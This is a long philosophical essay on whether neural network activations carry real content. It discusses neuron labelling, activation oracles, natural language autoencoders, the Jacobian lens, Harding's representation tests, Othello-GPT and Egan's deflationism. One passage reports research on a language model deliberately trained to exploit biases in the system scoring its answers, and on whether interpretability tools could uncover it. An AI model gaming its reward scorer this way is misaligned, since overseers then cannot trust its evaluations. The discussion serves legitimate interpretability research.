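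Cappelen and Dever defend a form of inheritance. They start from externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system that has it. On Saul Kripke's version, a name refers to a person because somebody gave that person the name and others passed it on, so people can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. The bank's network, SmartCredit, could likewise inherit a connection to high-risk borrowers from the assessors whose scores it learned to match. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as her teacher did, and a network presumably has no such intention. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on humans, and that a theory for AI should keep their general pattern without the human details. They suggest deciding what to keep by how much knowledge people can gain from the system under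 a given assignment of contents, a standard that does involve interpreters.

This account fits outputs better than activations. Lucie, the bank's customer, points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and is part of a large computation that assesses her creditworthiness as a whole. Lucie is sceptical, but no assessor gave that neuron a score, so it isn't obvious what content it could have inherited. A defender could answer that training shaped the neuron to carry something from the old cases to the final score. Its content would then depend mostly on its training history, as in teleosemantics.

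In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that a model can acquire meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs expressions (E) with communicative intents (I). These intents are typically about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that a model couldn't work out the intents from them. On their view, if the model's output makes sense, that is because readers supply the intents.

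Bender and Koller's argument is about what a model can learn, and Cappelen and Dever don't need to claim that SmartCredit understands anything. The two pairs would disagree about whether any content would remain without readers. Suppose everyone disappeared, and a language model went on watering a greenhouse according to typed reports from moisture sensors. One of its states responds to the word "dry", and the tomatoes get water when they need it because the reports connect that state to the condition of the soil. The model got the word from people, as every English-speaking child does. Nobody is left to interpret the state, but it still helps explain why the tomatoes survive. So a network's content could come from people originally without depending on interpreters now. Searle would call this only "as-if" content, since on his view real content requires a connection to consciousness, and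 no experiment on activations would change his mind.

### Labels that a language model writes

A sparse autoencoder may have millions of directions, too many for people to label, so researchers often have a language model write the labels. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a widely used method in 2023, originally for single neurons:

1. Collect passages that strongly activate the neuron or direction, and record its activation on each token.
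2. Show these to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates it.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or higher.

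On the 10,000 photographs, with φ treated as either active or inactive, the same score is 0.92 for "horse" and 0.97 for "horse or cow at night". But a labelling model might never generate the second label. If it were given a dozen of the photographs that activate φ, chosen at random, there would be about a one in three chance that none showed a cow. If the test photographs also included no cows at night, both labels would score 0.97.

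A perfect score would show only that a description fits the neuron's activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) used interventions to check GPT-4's labels for neurons. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

A dictionary can also lack a direction for the concept that matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a language model that its developers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a direction for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a biased scorer, and it didn't reliably help the agents find the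 cause of the model's behaviour.

### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods produce sentences instead of short labels. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The researchers already know the answers to the training questions, for instance because an earlier instruction told the other model what to do. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models, which they call oracles, on a wider range of tasks and found that this consistently improved them. In one demonstration, the model under study had learned to make a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the aim of the game and the secret word from the activations.

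A correct answer may still reveal little about how the studied model works. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem it calls text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and then answers from that text. For example, given an activation from a sentence about an animal that spins webs, an oracle could recover the sentence and infer "spider" itself, whether or not the studied model had done so. Researchers have long had the same worry about powerful probes, but it is stronger for oracles because an oracle is itself a language model that knows about spiders.

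Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a fairly simple method and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident answers with no apparent basis. When asked why a model had answered as it did in a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a question gives an oracle something to build a plausible answer around.

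Their own method asks no questions. It uses two networks, both made from copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second, which sees only the text, tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training adjusts both to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

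Here h̄ is the average activation, so a method that always predicted the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The networks were first trained on summaries written by another language model, after which they scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score shows that the text carries a lot of information about the activation, but the two networks could in principle have developed a private code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' ordinary meaning. But many of the sentences are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims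 about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was not reliable enough to use for checking individual claims.

The text may describe something the studied model doesn't use, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with interventions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The text for the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, a likely rhyme for the next line. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the edited text contained "mouse", so the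 steering might just have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The instructions rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even one. After an edit from "reward" to "penalty", the model gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, although neither word is a number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

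### Words the network is disposed to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which came out in July 2026, gets its labels from the studied network without training a second one. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the current token and later ones. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, this gives a matrix for each layer:

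J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

The researchers multiply an activation by this matrix, then apply the network's own step for turning its final layer into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation, on average across contexts, makes the network more likely to produce. This method also gives each token its own direction in the layer. The researchers call the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions J-space.

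When a model received the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps worked 70% of the time in two larger models and 54% in a smaller one. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, and that the swap didn't work just because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8".

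A direction that many later processes can use should also give the right result for different questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to fit China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present.

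An experiment with a Spanish passage most clearly shows the difference between a label fitting a direction and the network using that direction. The lens showed "Spanish" in four different tasks, and the researchers replaced it with "French" in each. When the model had to name the language, it answered "French", and when it had to name a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. So the network relies on the direction in only two of the four tasks, although the label fits all four equally well. Anthropic's summary of the work also stresses that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech and correct grammar.

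A concept may be located partly outside its J-space direction. The researchers used another method to find the activation pattern for each unspoken intermediate concept, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the inside part fixed. So the inside part has most of the effect on these answers, though the outside part may matter for tasks they didn't test.

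The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the list doesn't show how the network combines them. If a language model had a direction like φ, the lens might list "horse" and "cow", but it couldn't show whether the direction meant "horse or cow at night" or reflected uncertainty between the two animals. The lens also connects a direction to the token "horse", not to horses. A person reading the list makes the connection to horses from her knowledge of English, unless the network has inherited that connection too.

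## How to test for representation without choosing a theory

Steering and ablation can show whether a network relies on φ, regardless of where a researcher thinks φ's content comes from. Harding bases a general test for representation on this idea, using three operational criteria, or conditions that an experiment can check. She offers them as a basis for theories of content rather than a complete theory, and hopes that supporters of teleosemantic and inferential-role theories will add their own requirements.

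### Harding's three criteria

Harding divides a network at the layer under study into an encoder, which turns an input s into activations h(s), and a decoder, which turns h(s) into the network's output. A task D is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A property Z is a set of labels, such as "horse" and "no horse", one of which is correct for each input. For the image model, D could be naming the animals in the 10,000 photographs, with the loss measuring how good each output is.

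The activations that a layer produces across the task represent Z if they meet three criteria:

1. Information: they carry information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform D.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations for an input in D could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

A layer meets the information criterion if a researcher can train a probe whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. Harding applies this criterion to the whole set of activations, because a single message is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

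For the other two criteria, a researcher has to know how the decoder reads Z. A list of every multiplication the decoder performs wouldn't show which of them, if any, amount to reading "horse". Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the decoder, and considers every successful probe that is a plausible model of how the decoder might read the property. She leaves open exactly which probes are plausible, but researchers might, for instance, accept only linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

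She then defines three interventions, each a function a that replaces h(s) with a(h(s)). In the formulas, g is any plausible probe, and g(h(s)) gives the probabilities g assigns to the labels.

- An ablate intervention makes every probe less certain, so that H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))).
- A modify intervention moves every probe's prediction towards a chosen distribution q over the labels, so that D_KL(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g(h(s))). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are the same.
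- A correct intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the true label of the input.

All three must also satisfy a control condition, which is that probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions as before.

The network uses its information about Z on an input if ablating that information makes the output worse in an expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children", and a researcher ablates the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99% before the ablation, she should expect it to split the probability evenly between "is" and "are" afterward. If it switches to "was", the output may also be worse, but the change has nothing to do with singular and plural, so the intervention probably disturbed something else.

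Similarly, h(s) misrepresents Z if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way. To test whether a model classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, a researcher would change the activations so that the probes predict "noun" instead of "verb". She would then check whether the model gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

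### A case with two numbers

Suppose a layer has only two units, and a photograph of a horse produces the activations (3, 1). A linear probe takes the first number, x, and computes the probability of "horse" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 0.95. Setting the first number to 0 is an ablate intervention, since the probe then gives a probability of 0.5. Reversing its sign is a modify intervention towards "no horse". We can compare two decoders that apply the same function as the probe, one to the first number and the other to the second.

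| Activations | Probe's probability of "horse" | Output of a decoder that reads the first number | Output of a decoder that reads the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Ablated: (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Reversed: (−3, 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

Only the decoder that reads the first number uses what the probe found. Both networks have the same encoder, so the probe is equally accurate on both, and more probing couldn't tell them apart. If the photograph had shown a cow at night, the reversal would have been a correct intervention and would have improved the answer of the network that reads the first number. By Harding's test, that network's activations would then have misrepresented the cow.

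The same numbers illustrate Harding's objection to iterative null-space projection, a common way to ablate a property. Researchers train a linear probe, remove from the activations everything the probe reads, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until linear probes no longer find the property. Here, one round turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). Suppose another probe, for whether the animal is facing the camera, reads the sum of the two numbers. The projection reduces that sum from 4 to 1, and the probe's probability from 0.98 to 0.73. If the output gets worse, the researcher can't tell whether the network needed the information about horses or about the animal's pose. Some such overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions.

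The projection also makes the probe as uncertain as possible, although an ablate intervention only needs to increase its uncertainty. Changing the activations to (1, 3) would lower the probability of "horse" to 0.73 and keep the sum at 4. This would still disturb any probe that reads only the second number. Harding accepts that an intervention can rarely leave everything else unchanged, but the evidence gets weaker as the disturbance gets larger.

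She also objects that a nonlinear probe may still detect the property after the projection, so the method works only if the decoder reads the property linearly. She thinks the method can still provide coarse evidence, but suggests instead changing the activations by gradient descent, with a penalty for altering other probes' predictions.

Researchers can patch activations without using probes, but Harding sees a different problem with this method. Replacing the activations for a cow at night with those for a cow in daylight corrects the network only if the daylight activations represent the cow correctly. A researcher who is trying to find out what the activations represent can't assume this.

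### A network that predicts Othello moves

The standard example of such tests uses Othello-GPT, the model that learned only from lists of moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on who owns which squares, and the lists don't include this information.

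Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was then illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They trained another model on games with one of the four possible opening moves removed, which excluded a quarter of the game tree. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

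The probe that misclassified only 1.7% of the squares was nonlinear, and the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% in an untrained network. But as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out, a probe could in principle recover the list of moves from the activations and then itself work out the board from that list. To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state for one square. In Harding's terms, this approximates a modify intervention. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves omitted as errors. Over 1,000 edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions.

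In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach. The model made even fewer errors, 0.06 on average compared with 2.59 for the original predictions. In any legal game the moves determine the board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks some complicated fact about the moves. But the model's predictions followed the edited boards even though no legal list of moves leads to them. This is evidence that the model uses the state, and also some reason to describe the state's content in terms of the board rather than the moves.

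Li and colleagues had to edit several layers, because when they changed a disc in one layer, the next layer partly restored the original. Harding warns that such backup mechanisms can hide the effect of an intervention. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a property.

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear because their linear probes always misclassified at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black", "white" and "empty" with "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for the new labels were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for the old ones. To see why, suppose that a direction scores +1 for the current player's discs and −1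 for the opponent's. A black disc scores +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so no threshold on that direction separates black discs from white ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies of up to 99.5% for the new labels and adds that they are the more natural choice because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's.

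Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer, and the model then made 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with gradient descent. Nonlinear probes for black and white were up to 98.7% accurate, and edits based on them worked, so "black" and "mine" both pass Harding's tests if nonlinear probes count as plausible. If only linear probes do, only "mine" passes. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, alternating with each turn, which is some independent evidence for "mine".

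The claim that the model represents the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Fewer squares are empty by then, so the model may be able to find legal moves by simpler rules. But editing its internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so it seems to use the board alongside other methods. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites later evidence that the model relies partly on a patchwork of heuristics. These results don't count against the claim that it represents the board.

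Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and high similarity between the board features the models learned. The original finding was therefore not limited to one model.

### When a successful intervention misleads

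An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. Suppose a layer has three units, and a photograph of a horse produces (1, 0, 1) while one of a teapot produces (−1, 0, −1). The decoder adds twice the second number to the third and answers "horse" if the result is positive. The second number is 0 for every photograph, so the answer depends only on the third. The first number tracks horses equally well, but the decoder ignores it.

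A researcher who doesn't know this chooses the direction that weights the first two units equally. She replaces the teapot's component along this direction with the horse photograph's. The teapot's activations change from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), the decoder's result rises from −1 to 1, and the network now answers "horse". The patch took information from the first unit, which the decoder ignores, and passed it on through the second, which normally does nothing. The researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this direction.

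Ablation would mislead her too. Removing the component along this direction from the horse photograph leaves (½, −½, 1), and the decoder's result falls from 1 to 0. She could discover the problem by patching the first two units separately, since neither patch has any effect by itself. Harding's definition of a modify intervention would also exclude the original patch, because a probe on the third unit gives the same prediction before and after it. But nobody can train every plausible probe. Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample, and a small sample might not include the one on the third unit.

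Causal abstraction is more ambitious because it tests a whole algorithm. Researchers write down an algorithm with internal variables, such as one for whether there is a horse, and look for a map from the network's activations to values of those variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs always agree, the algorithm counts as an abstract description of what the network computes. Harding considers her interventions compatible with this method and an aid to it that requires few resources.

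The result depends on which maps researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is acceptable, however complicated, then under reasonable assumptions every network matches every algorithm. Roughly, if each input produces different activations, a powerful enough map can identify the input from them and look up whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. Sutter and colleagues also found such maps for language models with random weights. With these maps, the models perfectly matched an algorithm for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", although a model with random weights can't do this task.

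Researchers therefore have to restrict the maps, just as they restrict probes. Most use linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. This choice can affect the content researchers ascribe, as it did with "black" and "mine" in Othello-GPT. But the choice is an assumption about the format in which a network stores information, and people with different theories of content could accept it.

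### Leaving out misrepresentation

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R of a system to represent a feature z, where "feature" means a possible content:

1. R carries information about z, meaning that their mutual information is above zero.
2. The system can exploit this information, so that its behaviour can depend on R in a way that fits the content.
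3. Exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to z, which small changes in the circumstances would not disrupt.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. But nothing a driver does with the map relates to that ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink for her.

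Under Harding's criteria, a state represents a property only for a particular task, D. Yetman's account leaves out D because Yetman thinks it makes the claim less useful as an explanation. If someone has a map of Toronto, that should help explain how she gets between any two points in the city, not just how she makes one particular trip. Yetman also leaves out Harding's condition on misrepresentation, because success doesn't depend on accuracy alone.

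These conditions suit Yetman's main argument, that language models don't work only like look-up tables, which store an output for each input. Othello-GPT could predict legal moves in games with an opening it had never seen, for which such a table would have no entries. But the conditions don't help us choose between labels for φ. φ carries information about horses, and also about the wider class of horses and cows at night. Later layers exploit this information, and the answer "horse" is robustly related to both. By Yetman's conditions, φ seems to represent both, and neither label makes the other incorrect. Yetman could accept this, since the paper leaves open what language models represent.

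Baker and colleagues sort the uses of "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels, and think the levels suit different research projects. At the least restrictive level, a representation is any state that carries information. By this standard, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture all at once.

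At the next level, the information must also be useful for some goal, or in a format that the system could use. People sometimes see a face in an electric socket. Suppose the socket produces exactly the same response in the brain's face area as a real face does. Going by information alone, we could say that the area represents faces or face-like objects, so it made no mistake. But if we assume the area's goal is to recognise other people, its response to the socket is an error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that we can't settle disagreements about which goal is right at this level.

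The most demanding level requires the system to use the state, which researchers usually establish by intervening on it. This may still not show what the state represents. Researchers know which part of the frog's brain controls its strike, for example, but still debate what that part represents.

### What the task and the labels decide

Harding's test does identify errors, so we can use it to compare the two labels for φ. Suppose D is the task of naming the animal, and φ largely controls the answer "horse". To correct φ according to the label "horse", we lower it for the 90 cows at night that activate it and raise it for the 50 horses that don't. This should improve the answer in all 140 cases.

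Correcting φ to match the label "horse or cow at night" means raising it for the same 50 horses and for the 10 cows at night that don't activate it. This should help with the horses but would push the network towards the wrong answer for the 10 cows. It would also leave φ unchanged for the 90 cows that the network calls horses. So although φ carries more information about "horse or cow at night", the interventions support "horse".

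Now suppose the farmer who uses the answer "horse" as an alarm wants it to go off for any horse, and for any cow outside at night. For this task, corrections by the wider label help in all 60 cases, while corrections by the label "horse" would silence 90 alarms he wants. By Harding's test, φ then represents horses and cows at night, and its response to a cow at night is no longer an error.

The choice of D therefore sets the standard of correctness. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a network's states could represent the world without human interpreters. She argues that even if they couldn't, people would still need a principled way to identify and manipulate representations. That seems right, and for many purposes the developers' objective is an obvious choice of D. But informational, teleosemantic and interpreter-based theories disagree about what makes a response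 an error, and stipulating a task postpones that disagreement. If a researcher is asked why the right task is naming the animal rather than guarding the farmer's field, she has to mention something like what training rewarded or what people want the network for.

An experiment can compare only the candidate contents that somebody has thought to use as Z. If Z is "horse-like outline", the content Neander's theory favours, then a cow at night has that outline and φ needs no correction. Harding notes that theories like Neander's usually don't count a response as misrepresentation when the system is working properly in an unhelpful environment. A supporter of such a theory could accept that lowering φ improves the answer and still deny that φ was wrong, so Harding's misrepresentation test isn't completely neutral in this respect.

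Under the control condition, no change to φ alone strictly counts as a correct intervention for either "horse" or "horse or cow at night", because probes for both labels would use the score on φ, and lowering it changes both predictions. To compare the labels, a researcher has to exempt the rival label from the control condition. Harding says that when two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that nobody can control for one while changing the other, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

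### Meeting the conditions of every theory

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take a key condition from each main family of theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. They argue that the models have internal states that carry information, affect the models' outputs, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. If every theory implies that the models represent something, we can accept that they do without knowing which theory is true.

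Othello-GPT is Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence for information and causal effects. For reasoning, they rely partly on work by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences from processes with hidden states. The activations encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far, even when these probabilities formed a complicated fractal pattern. They also encoded information about what might come after the next token. For structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite Patel and Pavlick's experiment on colours. Yetman reports that a language model was given 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. When the experimenters rotated the whole colour space,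 which changed every code but kept the relations between colours, the model did just as well.

The evidence for the different conditions comes from different states in different models. Othello-GPT's board directions carry information and affect its predictions, while the colour experiment tested another model's answers and didn't examine its activations. The argument makes it likely that, for each theory, some state in some model meets the key condition that Goldstein and Levinstein take from it. Showing that all the theories ascribe content to a single state would require testing that state against every condition. Each key condition is also only part of its theory. Dretske, for instance, required more for belief than carrying information.

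Even if φ met every condition, the theories would assign it different contents. The table applies each theory to φ, assuming φ meets that theory's other requirements.

| Theory | Label for φ | Is φ's response to a cow at night an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's definition of information | Horse or cow at night | No |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Horse, or a set of pixel patterns, depending on which causes count | Only if the label is "horse" |
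| Neander's teleosemantics | Horse-like outline | No |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Horse, or photograph that people label "horse" | Yes |
| Shea's task functions | Horse, if the task is to name the animal | Yes |
| Inferential role | Horse, if φ leads to predictions that fit only horses | Only if the label is "horse" |

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open which things in the world language models represent, so this disagreement doesn't refute their argument. But it limits what we can conclude without choosing a theory. If all the theories ascribe some content to φ, a researcher can say that φ represents something. She would have to choose a theory to say that φ misrepresented a cow as a horse, because on Neander's theory φ represented the cow correctly.

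## How networks might be explained without real content

Even if a researcher knew which photographs activate φ, how the network computes it, and what the later layers do with it, Neander and Millikan could still disagree about whether φ misrepresented the cow. Frances Egan thinks settling that disagreement would add nothing to the researcher's explanation. On her deflationary account, a mathematical and causal description of a mechanism is the whole explanation, and people add content afterwards to suit their purposes.

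### Theory and gloss

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, divides what scientists say about a capacity such as vision into a "theory proper" and a "gloss". The theory proper has three parts:

1. The mathematical function that the mechanism computes.
2. The algorithm, structures and processes by which it computes that function.
3. The ecological component, which consists mostly of facts about which things in the normal environment go with which internal states.

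Egan holds that these parts together explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it sometimes fails. They don't include the claim that a state represents an edge or a face, which belongs to the gloss. The gloss is an informal description that connects the theory, which describes a function applied to light intensities, to what people wanted to know, which was how animals see edges. It also helps scientists keep track of what happens inside the system. Early in a project, they can use it in place of a theory that nobody has worked out yet, as when a vision scientist writes of "edge" structures before knowing what they are.

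Different purposes call for different glosses. Someone studying the frog's ecology might say that the state in its visual system means "fly", while someone studying how its eyes work might prefer "small, dark, moving thing". Egan doesn't think any further fact makes one of them right. But a gloss has to fit the facts. Nobody could justify interpreting the frog's states as share prices, because they don't track the stock market. Unlike Dennett, Egan also regards the vehicles as real structures whose causal roles don't depend on how anyone interprets them.

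Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. One mapping groups its physical states into types, and a second assigns a number to each type. The machine adds if the states assigned to n and m cause it to enter the state assigned to n + m. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents and includes them in the theory proper, unlike edges and flies. A network that does arithmetic is a good test of her account because its task involves only numbers.

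### A network that adds on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues described such a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b between 0 and 112, it has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the answer for 50 and 80 is 17.

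The network makes use of this. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers go around. The network then combines the points for a and b, approximately as follows:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the point for a + b. The last step scores every possible answer c:

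cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise.

The arithmetic is easy on an ordinary clock, where the 12 numbers are 30 degrees apart. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (½, −√3/2), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−√3/2, ½). The first identity gives the new point's first coordinate as −√3/4 + √3/4 = 0, and the second gives its other coordinate as ¾ + ¼ = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, where the number 3 is, which is correct because five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

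With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network that Nanda and his colleagues studied separates them more clearly by adding up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbours score −1.97. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's activity, its answers became much worse, but removing the other frequencies did not make them worse.

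We can give this explanation with or without numbers as contents.

| Step | With number-contents | As operations on vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network represents a and b as angles. | Each input token selects a vector, which places it at a point on each of five circles. |
| 2 | It adds the angles, and so represents a + b. | Later layers multiply and add the coordinates of the two points, which gives a third point on each circle. |
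| 3 | It compares a + b with every possible answer and chooses the one that matches. | The last layer takes the dot product of the third points with fixed points for each output token, and the highest total wins. |

The vector version explains everything that happens between the input and the output. The number version also explains why the output is correct, since the tokens are only labels until somebody decides that one of them stands for 50. Numbers helped researchers find the mechanism too, because the waves in the activations would look like noise if the tokens weren't listed in numerical order.

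But the mechanism doesn't determine which number each token stands for. Suppose we double every number and subtract 113 where necessary, so that the tokens for 50, 80 and 17 now stand for 100, 47 and 34. The network still adds correctly, because 100 + 47 = 147 and 147 − 113 = 34. Multiplying by any other whole number from 1 to 112 also works, so there are 112 ways to read the tokens as numbers that the network adds. Only the developers' convention picks one of them. *Troubles with mathematical contents* objects that Egan's mathematical contents don't meet widely accepted requirements for a theory of content, and the 112 readings suggest that determinacy is a problem for them here.

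Egan seems willing to accept this. In the summary of her book, she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a specific vector, because the interpretation just follows from describing the mechanism as computing a certain function. The description is justified if it captures the causes behind the capacity, while the interpretation, like all content on her view, has only a pragmatic rationale. Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that if cognitive content is a gloss, and it partly determines which computation is being performed, then the computation is partly a gloss too, though Egan wants it to be part of the theory. For the adding network, she could avoid a similar problem with numbers by claiming only what all 112 readings share, which is that the network combines tokens the way addition on a circle combines numbers.

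The algorithm isn't unique either. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, another paper from 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a different method, which they call the Pizza. They call the method above the Clock. A Pizza network averages the points for a and b, which gives the midpoint between them. The line from the centre of the circle through the midpoint indicates the sum, but the midpoint is closer to the centre if a and b are further apart. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that two numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on the others. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are both forms of a single,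 more abstract algorithm. Either way, we can't tell which method a network uses from the claim that it "represents the sum".

### Fictions, uses and models

Other philosophers also doubt that explanations need a real relation between a state and its content, but for different reasons. Mark Sprevak has discussed, but not endorsed, fictionalism, the view that claims about content are useful but untrue. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* says that a fictionalist explains the success of such claims by appealing to a pretence in which neural activity represents things. "This point represents 17" would then be like "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street".

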